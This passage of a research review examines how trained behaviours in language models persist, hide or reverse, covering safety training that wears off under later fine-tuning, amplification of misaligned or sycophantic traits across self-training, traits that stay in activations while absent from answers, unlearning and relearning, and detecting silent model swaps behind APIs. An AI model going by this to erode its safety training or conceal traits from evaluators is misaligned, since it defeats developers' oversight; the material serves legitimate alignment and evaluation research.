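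General ability is a poor sign that a trained behaviour persists. De la Fuente and Conmy started with two published versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to apply a written philosophy. That earlier training had made murder and exfiltration (smuggling material out of a system) rarer in simulated scenarios. They then trained both versions on the model's own answers to generic questions. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, recovered while the trained behaviour wore off. At its worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement. The other, which had been trained on synthetic documents before any example answers, lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

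*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason why the effects of early training last longer. In its mathematical model, a network trained on some of the specialised data during pretraining builds separate features for it. Later fine-tuning data doesn't vary along those features, so gradient updates don't change them. A network trained on the specialised data only after pretraining has to alter features that other tasks also use, and the next round of training can overwrite them.

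Further training can also change a behaviour that was never trained. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' probabilities of naming particular animals rose and fell during fine-tuning on data with no preference for any animal. The probabilities that were highest initially fluctuated most. The test of further training therefore needs a control model.

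The saved weights may not contain everything that affects later behaviour. Many optimisers keep a running average of past gradients and go on applying it for some time. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026), the influence of earlier data remained in that average and did not affect the model's outputs until later updates on unrelated data. Two checkpoints with identical weights could therefore diverge under identical further training, unless the researchers reset the optimiser first.

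### Training on a model's own outputs

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and a trait might fade, persist or grow as each model is trained on the previous one's output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, harmful advice ("misalignment") and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. They trained a first model on examples of a trait, trained the next model on the first one's outputs, and so on. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to 12 questions for each trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the first model's at any point from the fourth cycle on.

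Most traits stayed roughly level or decayed over repeated training cycles. With supervised fine-tuning, bliss could stay level for 20 cycles. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the models wrote and learned from free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for the NVIDIA trait and two for misalignment.

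Roe and colleagues then repeated cases of amplification under supervised fine-tuning. When they kept the first model and changed only the later random choices, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, amplification recurred in one of 170 runs. This was partly because having a few more or fewer examples changed the first model greatly, so a retrained one often had too little of the trait to amplify.

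In preference training, each model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, lucky and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Roe and colleagues attribute the amplification to continual training, but continual training can't be sufficient, because continuing from the previous checkpoint produced no amplification in the document experiments. The repeated push away from the original model's answers probably matters too.

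The restarts also limit what these experiments show about structural change. In the main supervised and document experiments, every cycle began with a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait passed between cycles only through text and had to be learned again each time. Its survival for 20 cycles is therefore evidence about the data and doesn't show how durable the trait is in any one network's weights.

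### Lasting style and hidden traits

A persistent behaviour can be little more than a change in style. In one of the amplified supervised runs, the judge gave the final lucky model roughly the maximum score, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis associated with luck. The judge rated the models from continual preference training as fairly coherent, but their sentences had become much shorter by the fourth cycle. Someone who tracked only the trait score would have reported a deepening belief in luck. Roe and colleagues noticed the problem because they also tracked sentence length, the share of emojis and how improbable the text was under the original model.

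A trait can also remain inside a network without showing in its answers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs made up of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten generations. Although the later models never trained on text about owls, they mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers after the first step and 21.1% by the tenth generation when asked to choose an animal. The original model did so in none of 300 answers. Vo and colleagues ran three chains but chose two of the starting models because more of their output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

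On the same prompts, they measured how far each model's activations had moved in the "owl" direction:

π = v · (h_model − h_original)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and v is the unit vector in the direction that owl training had moved the starting models of the other two chains. A positive π means the model has moved in that direction. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but π stayed positive on every prompt.

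They also pushed the original model's activations in the direction of a tenth-generation model's shift, and it began to mention owls even without the system prompt, so the direction can produce the behaviour. The tenth-generation model's own shift was evidently not enough to do this, though there were too few answers to rule out a rate of a few per cent. Still, anyone who tested that model only with the empty system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. Sheikh's weakened model is a related case, since five updates of reasoning training restored most of its lost accuracy.

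### When the score creates the jump

A behaviour that appears abruptly may suggest that the network has reorganised, but the scoring method can create the abruptness. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the network gets each part right with probability s, independently of the others, it scores s¹⁰:

| Each part right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
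| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives this relation for exact-match scoring in general. The score barely changes while the network's accuracy on each part improves from 50 to 70%, then rises steeply as accuracy improves further.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, arise in this way. Most of the jumps became smooth curves when they plotted continuous measures, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a similar case, in which models scored near zero until about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute and then improved suddenly. The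 questions took several steps, and in one set the last step was simple division, which is hardly new for a large model. Errors that accumulate across steps may explain the pattern.

But scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained from different seeds, replacing exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer. On addition problems that tested generalisation to new lengths, the networks still fell into separate clusters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that a rise from 10 to 100% is a large improvement whatever the curve looks like on another measure. It also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where it finds breaks remain. The evidence from seeds is more relevant to structural change than the argument about size, because a large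 improvement can still be gradual.

Most of this debate concerns models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, which a threshold in one score could not produce. A smooth curve does not prove that no structural change occurred, since He and colleagues' parity network changed its mechanism while its accuracy stayed near 100%. Roe and colleagues' 15-point rule is also a threshold, so a run that gained 14 points would count as no amplification.

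### Detecting changes in hosted models

Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface can't save a checkpoint or control its further training. They can, however, send the same prompts on different dates and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of answers using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

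MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the first batch, b and b′ are answers from the second, and E is an average. For two answers to the same prompt, k counts the positions where they have the same token. If nothing has changed, answers agree as often across the batches as within them, and the distance is close to zero. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) as different from the Llama weights Meta had published.

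Token probabilities carry more information than the chosen tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They average these over repeated requests and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. In controlled experiments, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. The method's use is limited because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

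Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only its output tokens. They search for "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. If a change in the weights raises one tied token's score by 0.01, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.001 magnifies the score gap a thousandfold, so the probability rises to 99.995%. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to a different model.

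Numerical noise makes log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so a test for exact equality would constantly raise false alarms. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the difference between adjacent periods was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Comparing each difference with the endpoint's own recent history filters out noise but can miss gradual change.

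Providers' own labels don't reliably show whether a model's behaviour has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. They recorded the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. Each name, including those with a fixed date, produced between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Yet log-probability tracking had found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025. The two results come from different periods, but together they suggest that the fingerprint often changes when the outputs hardly do.

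Quantisation may leave almost no trace in a model's text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised versions, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test detected 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation well in their own experiments, but Cai and colleagues found that its power on smaller models was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

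Honest providers also choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by finding the one temperature that best fits a whole batch of answers, then counting the answers that are still highly improbable under the claimed model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. One exception was the previous release of the same Qwen model. With ordinary user settings, the test detected that release 69% of the time when one provider served it and never when the developer's own platform did.

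### Why output tests can't identify the cause

A positive result means only that two distributions differ, and the size of the difference is a poor guide to the cause. Gao and colleagues found that some hosted versions of a Llama model were further from the published weights than a different model would have been. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of genuine replacements, but also 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort of the same model had changed. The audit's estimate of the share of traffic that another model had answered separated the two better, averaging 0.53 for replacements and 0.14 for changes in reasoning effort.

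Reorganisation and replacement are even harder to tell apart. A provider could fine-tune a model until it solves problems by a new method, or swap in another model that imitates the fine-tuned one, and the answers could change in the same way. A reorganisation that left the outputs unchanged would go undetected. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking doesn't even distinguish a model update from a change in the provider's infrastructure.

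Better records could reduce this ambiguity, though more queries can't remove it. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss secure hardware that signs each answer and ties it to a specific set of weights and settings. If the record identified the weights separately from the settings, users could tell new weights from a new system prompt. The provider would still need to disclose whether the new weights came from further training of the old ones, and someone would have to examine both sets to find out whether the network had reorganised.

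## Whether a change can be reversed

Anyone who has saved a network's earlier weights can undo a later change by loading them. This works for both trivial drift and a complete reorganisation, so it doesn't show which occurred. A reversal test is informative only if someone tries to restore the old behaviour from the changed weights, without loading the saved ones.

Suppose training has moved the weights from θ₀ to θ₁. A researcher then applies a procedure P, such as more training, with data D and a budget of B updates:

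θ₂ = P(θ₁; D, B)

The change is reversible under this procedure, data and budget if a chosen measurement has a value for θ₂ within the baseline band around its value for θ₀. Behaviour can return to its old state even if the weights do not, as happened in the steered models whose edit survived later fine-tuning almost intact.

A network's outputs don't show whether a change is reversible in this sense. In the earlier example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) + 1·ReLU(−x), the second unit has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Setting the outgoing weight to 0 makes f zero for every negative input, and setting both weights to 0 has the same effect. Suppose we then train each version to give f(−1) = 1 again. The loss gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation, and the gradient for the incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight. If the incoming weight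 is still −1, the activation is 1, so the outgoing weight grows and the old function returns. If both weights are 0, both gradients are 0, so gradient updates can't restore the function.

### Removable weights

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, divides a model's weights into a fixed core and a removable part, such as a LoRA adapter. A "recoverability factor" then measures how much of a behavioural change a rollback undoes:

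RF = 1 − KL(original, after rollback) / KL(original, after adaptation)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, detaching the removable part gave an RF of 1 (full recovery), while changing the core weights gave an RF of 0. Konduru concludes that changes to shared weights are structurally irreversible.

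Both RF values follow from the design. The RF of 1 was predictable because detaching the adapter leaves the original network, whose core weights never changed. That experiment mainly confirms that the software works. The RF of 0 was predictable because Konduru kept no copy of the core weights and nothing restored them before the second measurement, so the two divergences in the formula were equal. Konduru's definition of irreversibility also leaves out retraining, the most obvious way to recover a lost behaviour.

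Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. One table gives recoverability of 30%, 40% and 10% for weight changes in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which conflicts with an RF of 0 throughout. Another lists a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 9.63, although that measure can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

Konduru's distinction is about record-keeping. A developer can undo full fine-tuning, apart from rounding error, by subtracting the saved difference between the new and old weights, but can't undo merging an adapter into the core without a copy of either the adapter or the original. The distinction matters to anyone who needs a guaranteed rollback, but it doesn't help classify the change, because an adapter can completely reorganise a computation while it is attached.

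### Four regimes of forgetting

Machine unlearning is training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used it to study when a loss can be reversed. They divide the test material into a forget set F, which the model should lose, and a retain set R, which it should keep. If E(θ, T) is the accuracy of weights θ on material T, the accuracy lost through unlearning and the loss that remains after relearning are

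Δ_unlearned(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θ_unlearned, T)

Δ_relearned(T) = E(θ₀, T) − E(θ_relearned, T)

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δ_unlearned is large for both F and R, and non-catastrophic if it is close to zero for R. It is reversible if Δ_relearned(F) is close to zero, and irreversible if it remains large. This gives four regimes:

| | Relearning restores F | Relearning does not restore F |
|---|---|---|
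| R survives unlearning | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| R collapses as well | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Developers who want to delete private or dangerous material are aiming for irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with two language models. They trained Yi-6B to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems. Their simplest method was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted data. They made either a single unlearning request or a sequence of up to 100, then had the models relearn through brief fine-tuning on no more data than the forget set contained.

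After 100 requests to Yi-6B, the outcome depended on the learning rate used for unlearning. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. In the table, each arrow points from the value after unlearning to the value after relearning on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on F | Accuracy on R | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
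| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

Reversibility also depended on the number of unlearning requests. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000005 reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 80.1% to zero. Relearning restored it to 77.8% after six unlearning requests but left it at zero after 100.

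The definitions don't specify what counts as "large" or "close to zero", so some cases are hard to classify. Unlearning a single request by gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's scores by 13.5 to 20.7 points on the forget set and 11.5 to 16 points on the retain set. Xu and colleagues call this case non-catastrophic, although that is a large loss on data the model was meant to keep. Two other methods, at the highest learning rate, reduced accuracy on the forget set to 2.3% and 7.9%. Relearning raised it to 45.5% and 61.3%, which recovered much of the loss but left both networks well short of the original.

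Whether a change counts as reversed also depends on the measurement. In the Yi-6B run that never recovered, Xu and colleagues applied a common privacy test for whether a text was in the training data. The test score returned to 74.5, slightly above the original 70.8, while accuracy on the forget set was still 2.1%.

### Data and budget

Xu and colleagues also varied the relearning data. They took a version of Yi-6B whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero and tried relearning with data from three sources, in four amounts measured as percentages of the forget set's size.

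| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

With the full amount of unrelated data, the network regained most of its accuracy without seeing any of the material it had forgotten, and its accuracy was still rising steeply. A researcher who had tried only a small amount of that data would have concluded that the loss was permanent.

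Methods that changed this network's weights little or not at all failed to restore its accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried rounding the weights to four bits, paraphrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get past a model's refusals) and supplying five examples from the forget set. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%. Retraining the network on the forget set then restored accuracy to 78.2%.

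They did find what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without a general collapse, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. But the relearning data came from the retain set and was half the size of the set of unlearning requests. In the main experiments, relearning on 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so this was a much easier test for the unlearning method. Unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 points, so the forgetting was only roughly targeted.

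Good recovery does not prove that a network had kept the documents it was meant to forget, because relearning on the forget set teaches their content directly. This probably also explains why some relearned models scored as high as 83.8%, above the original 78.9%, although Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's features. A network that regains its general ability to handle code and abstracts will also do better on particular examples it doesn't remember. Separating recovery from new learning requires a comparison model that never learned the material, and retraining a large language model to obtain one is usually too expensive.

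### Predicting recovery from the inside

Accuracy after unlearning was a poor guide to recovery, since 9.1 and 0.05% both look like total failure. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for internal measurements that would separate the reversible cases before any relearning. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They took the two leading directions in each layer of the original model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each. Mean PCA distance averages this movement over all L layers:

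d = (1/L) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are a layer's movements along its two directions. For Yi-6B, d was 133 after the irreversible unlearning (95% interval 60 to 206, across four seeds) and about 10 in the two reversible cases, where neither interval extended above 22.

Two other measures gave the same result. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs two networks represent as similar to one another, and equals 1 if the patterns match. CKA returned to nearly 1 in the reversible cases but stayed low in the irreversible one. Fisher information measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight. These sensitivities were permanently lower after the irreversible unlearning.

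Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating unlearning as a change to every layer. When the changes are small, they act mostly independently. A slight shift near the output can then ruin the answers while the earlier layers remain usable. Larger changes also interact across layers, and the combined distortion is harder to undo. They offer this as an intuition, and it does not predict where recovery will begin to fail.

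Mean PCA distance doesn't provide a general threshold either. A change with a distance of 40 was reversible in Qwen3-14B, where accuracy on the forget set recovered to 77.0%, but a change with a distance of 34 was irreversible in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even within one model, a smaller distance can go with worse recovery. After gradient ascent, a Llama-3-8B-Instruct network at a distance of 2.6 recovered to 77.2%. Another, unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises agreement with the unwanted text, was at a distance of 1.3 but recovered to only 43.6%. In the Yi-6B comparison, the learning rate alone would have separated the cases equally well. The measure is probably most useful for comparing runs of one method on one model.

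### Relearning savings

Zhou made the missing comparison by using invented facts, which no model could have learned in advance. The measure, relearning savings, goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 work on human memory. If someone relearns a forgotten list faster than they learn a comparable new one, some trace of the old list must have remained.

Zhou created 576 facts from six relations, eight possible answers to each and 12 invented entities per answer. One fact is that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium". Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on each fact under three different histories:

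| History | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code, and a different entity's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

The control history makes the names and answers equally familiar but never links them. The wrong history trains the model to give a different answer to the same question. Zhou rotated the facts so that each was used in all three histories, and set aside 192 for the final analysis. Zhou then trained all the models on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. Zhou retrained them on each correct fact separately, starting from a checkpoint 100 steps into that stream.

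The measurement starts with p, the probability of the correct answer among the eight possible ones, and converts it to log-odds:

L = log(p / (1 − p))

The gain after u updates is g(u) = L(u) − L(0). Zhou averaged the gains at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, and defined savings as the difference between the learned and control histories:

S = average over facts of (ḡ_learned − ḡ_control)

S averaged 0.177 nats across the three seeds (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162), and every 95% interval excluded zero. The effect is small, since a gain of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.19. The wrong history had no advantage over the control history (−0.002 nats), so mere practice at answering the question probably doesn't explain the savings.

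The familiar 18% figure comes from a separate conversion into updates. Facts the model had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9, and earlier learning saved about 0.69 of an update. Zhou measured the model after two and four updates but not after three, so this figure relies on interpolation. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by 16, so a researcher who checked only the end of relearning would have missed it.

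The main difficulty is that the model had not fully forgotten the learned facts. At the chosen checkpoint, they still had an advantage of 0.38 to 0.43 nats over the control facts before any relearning. S subtracts each history's starting level, but learning speed may also depend on that level. Zhou therefore compared facts with similar starting levels, and the estimated savings rose to between 0.22 and 0.26 nats. These adjustments rely on statistical models and can't remove differences that Zhou did not measure.

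Zhou had planned to wait until the two histories met the equivalence limit described earlier, a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.03, but they came no closer than 0.042. Even models that differed only in seed were never closer than 0.040 on average. Forcing deeper forgetting didn't help. One aggressive recipe reduced the remaining advantage to 0.09 nats, but it also raised perplexity to about 1,900, so the histories matched only because the model had stopped working.

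Savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, although the amount of visible forgetting changed considerably. In this experiment, apparent forgetting was a poor predictor of how quickly the model would relearn. The experiment covers only one small model and facts that are unusually easy to teach, and larger models may behave differently.

### Traces after behaviour has returned to baseline

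In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) looked for similar traces in broader behaviours, such as giving safe answers or writing positive film reviews. They trained models in three stages, first teaching the behaviour, then reversing it with opposing data, then teaching it again. To make the starting points comparable, they began the third stage from the second-stage checkpoint whose score was closest to the original model's.

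The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third, which Huang and colleagues call the rehearsal priming effect. This held for safety, positive and negative sentiment, and broadly misaligned behaviour, across three random seeds and several models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A network may therefore still differ from its earlier state even after its score has returned to the old value.

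The reversal in the second stage was fast however long the first had lasted. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a "rebound force", which depends on how narrow the trained behaviour is. In a simplified version of their theory, the force on the next token is

rebound = −p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bᵢ²

Here p₊ is the probability that the answer will have the trained behaviour, and p₋ is the probability that it won't. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each next token among answers with the behaviour, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities among answers without it. If every safe answer begins with the same word, Σ aᵢ² is 1. If safe answers are spread evenly over 20 openings, it is 20 × (1/20)² = 0.05, and the pull away from safety is much weaker.

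To test this, they trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on narrower sets started from the same score but lost their safety faster, even when they were then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This control matters because training on openly unsafe answers would be expected to undo safety training under any theory.

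Matching models by score controls for less than Zhou's design does. Two models can give safe answers equally often while one is much closer to giving more safe answers, just as Zhou's learned facts kept a hidden advantage. Models with a longer first stage may also have needed a different amount of reversal to reach the baseline, so their total training may have differed. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces in their theory in models of this size, and they present the experiments as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it.

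### Fast suppression and slow representational change

Neither Zhou nor Huang and colleagues located the trace they detected. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, used an artificial language in which they could follow such a trace. Every 16-token sequence starts as one symbol, which splits into two, then four, and so on. In the main experiment, each symbol could split in six interchangeable ways. The team trained a small transformer on the full language and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six ways.

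Before fine-tuning, about half of the splits in the model's output used the rules that were going to be deleted. That share quickly fell to nearly zero. To test whether the model could still process the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted split in its input with a deleted one that had the same meaning, and compared the activations. The activations remained almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps than the output took to change. The model could also still use deleted rules in its input to predict what came next. Much later, the activations diverged and the predictions got worse.

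Luo and colleagues explain the delay by the same contrast between steady and random movement that applied to OpenCoder's weights. With the Adam optimiser, t steps at learning rate η cover a distance of about ηt if they all point the same way, and about η√t if their directions are random. The time needed to cover a distance d is therefore

t ≈ d/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (d/η)² for random movement

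Tripling the learning rate should cut the time a change takes to a third if a steady push causes it, and to a ninth if random movement does. Across three learning rates, the loss of behaviour fit the pattern for a steady push, and the loss of representations fit the pattern for random movement.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The representations decayed just as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. In the other, they pulled the weights gently back towards their pretrained values, and the model still stopped using the deleted rules but could keep its representations of them.

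The same order of events appeared in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that step. The model recovered French immediately when training on French resumed before the deterioration, but much more slowly when it resumed afterwards. Tests on two published coding models showed a similar separation only in some cases, so the separation may be less clear in larger models.

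Luo and colleagues also used the artificial language to test directly whether relearning speed shows what a network has kept. They took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, retrained each on the full language, and compared them with a new network. Checkpoints that had lost the behaviour but not yet the representations relearned the three higher levels of rules much faster than the new network learned them. Once the representations were also gone, later checkpoints kept this advantage only for the top level.

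But relearning became slower well before the representations deteriorated, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and relearning had to undo that first. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, even while a linear probe could still read the relevant symbols almost perfectly. Anyone judging by relearning speed alone would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost the information. This part of the study used a single seed.

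### Hysteresis in preference training

Hysteresis is the dependence of the final state on the path taken, even when the final training conditions are the same. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested for it in DPO, the method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO has a setting called β, which Pollanen treats as the strength of the pressure to fit those preferences. (In DPO's original derivation, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so "pressure" may be the wrong description.)

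Pollanen trained Mistral-7B in two ways, both ending at β = 0.01. One used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The scores below are averages over five seeds. They measure how much more probable the model made the correct answer than a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favoured the correct answer.

| Skill | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
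|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The model that had passed through the higher β was worse on all three measures. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.76 for the difference in logic, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. A rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The logic score is based on only three questions, and the score for resistance to false claims on only two.

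A more serious problem is that one path was twice as long as the other. No model was trained at β = 0.01 for all 400 steps, so the loss could have come from the extra training rather than the higher β. The second half of the longer path may also have been too short for a slow recovery, and the scores might have converged after another 1,000 steps. Showing hysteresis would require paths of equal length and training until both scores stopped changing.

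Pollanen describes the loss as irreversible under this protocol. But the training used LoRA adapters, so detaching the adapter would restore the original Mistral exactly, and these models would score a perfect 1 on Konduru's measure.

### What an easy reversal can mean

A change that is easy to reverse may be superficial and have left the old mechanism in place. This was true of Luo and colleagues' model after it stopped using the deleted rules but before it lost its representations of them. Their evidence includes the speed of relearning, the model's activations, and its ability to still use the old rules when they appeared in its input.

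A genuine mechanism can also be easy to remove. The second unit in the worked example is the network's entire mechanism for negative inputs, yet changing one weight disables it. The house-number network's ability to read 9s was also real, but it disappeared after brief training without them. The effort needed to undo a change therefore depends on how vulnerable the new mechanism is to the method used, as well as on how much of the network the change reorganised.

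Huang and colleagues' safety results fit both explanations. A few steps may have removed a shallow tendency to refuse, or they may have disabled a more elaborate mechanism at one weak point. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the components that produce the answers before the first stage, after it and after the reversal. If the original components were active throughout and returned to their old role, the change was probably thin.

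The third possibility is that nothing was restored and the network learned the behaviour again. Zhou's control history addresses this directly. Where no such control exists, researchers can retrain the network on one part of the lost material and test it on another part that can't be inferred from the first. Unrelated invented facts would suit this test better than code or abstracts, which have a lot in common with one another.

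### What a failed reversal can mean

A reversal may fail because of general damage to the network. When Yi-6B did not recover from unlearning at the highest learning rate, its accuracy on the retain set also stayed near zero. The network had lost far more than the targeted material, so its failure to recover is not evidence that one mechanism had replaced another.

Recovery may also fail because there was too little retraining or the data was unsuitable. Xu and colleagues' network appeared beyond recovery after retraining on a small amount of unrelated data, but recovered most of its accuracy with a larger amount. A flat recovery curve is better evidence of a permanent loss than a low score at the end of a short run, but even a flat curve may only mean that gradient updates can't change the relevant weights, as when both weights of the second unit are zero.

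Trying to reverse a change sometimes causes further damage. In one run of NPO on Yi-6B, with six requests, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 71.6% after unlearning and was 71.2% after relearning. During relearning, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 24.7% to 2.0%. Xu and colleagues cite this run as an example of easily reversible forgetting, but relearning did not restore the lost accuracy. A gentler procedure might have restored it, so the run shows little about whether the forgetting was permanent.

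If a network resists relearning something, researchers should also train it on new material of equal difficulty, using the same procedure, to check whether it can still learn in general. Zhou used never-seen facts for this check. The model learned them in about four updates, so it had clearly kept its general ability to learn. If a network learns new material normally but can't recover the old, general damage is an unlikely explanation, although strong suppression of the old answers could still produce the same result.

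## What the loss landscape shows about structure

The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss at every possible setting of a network's weights. Near a trained checkpoint, the surface's shape shows which weight changes would make the network worse and which would hardly matter. A reorganisation may alter that shape, which researchers can measure without knowing in advance which behaviour or component to examine. They mainly measure how fast the low-loss region around one checkpoint shrinks as the permitted loss falls, and whether the loss rises along the path between two checkpoints.

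### The local learning coefficient

If a network has a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4).

| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
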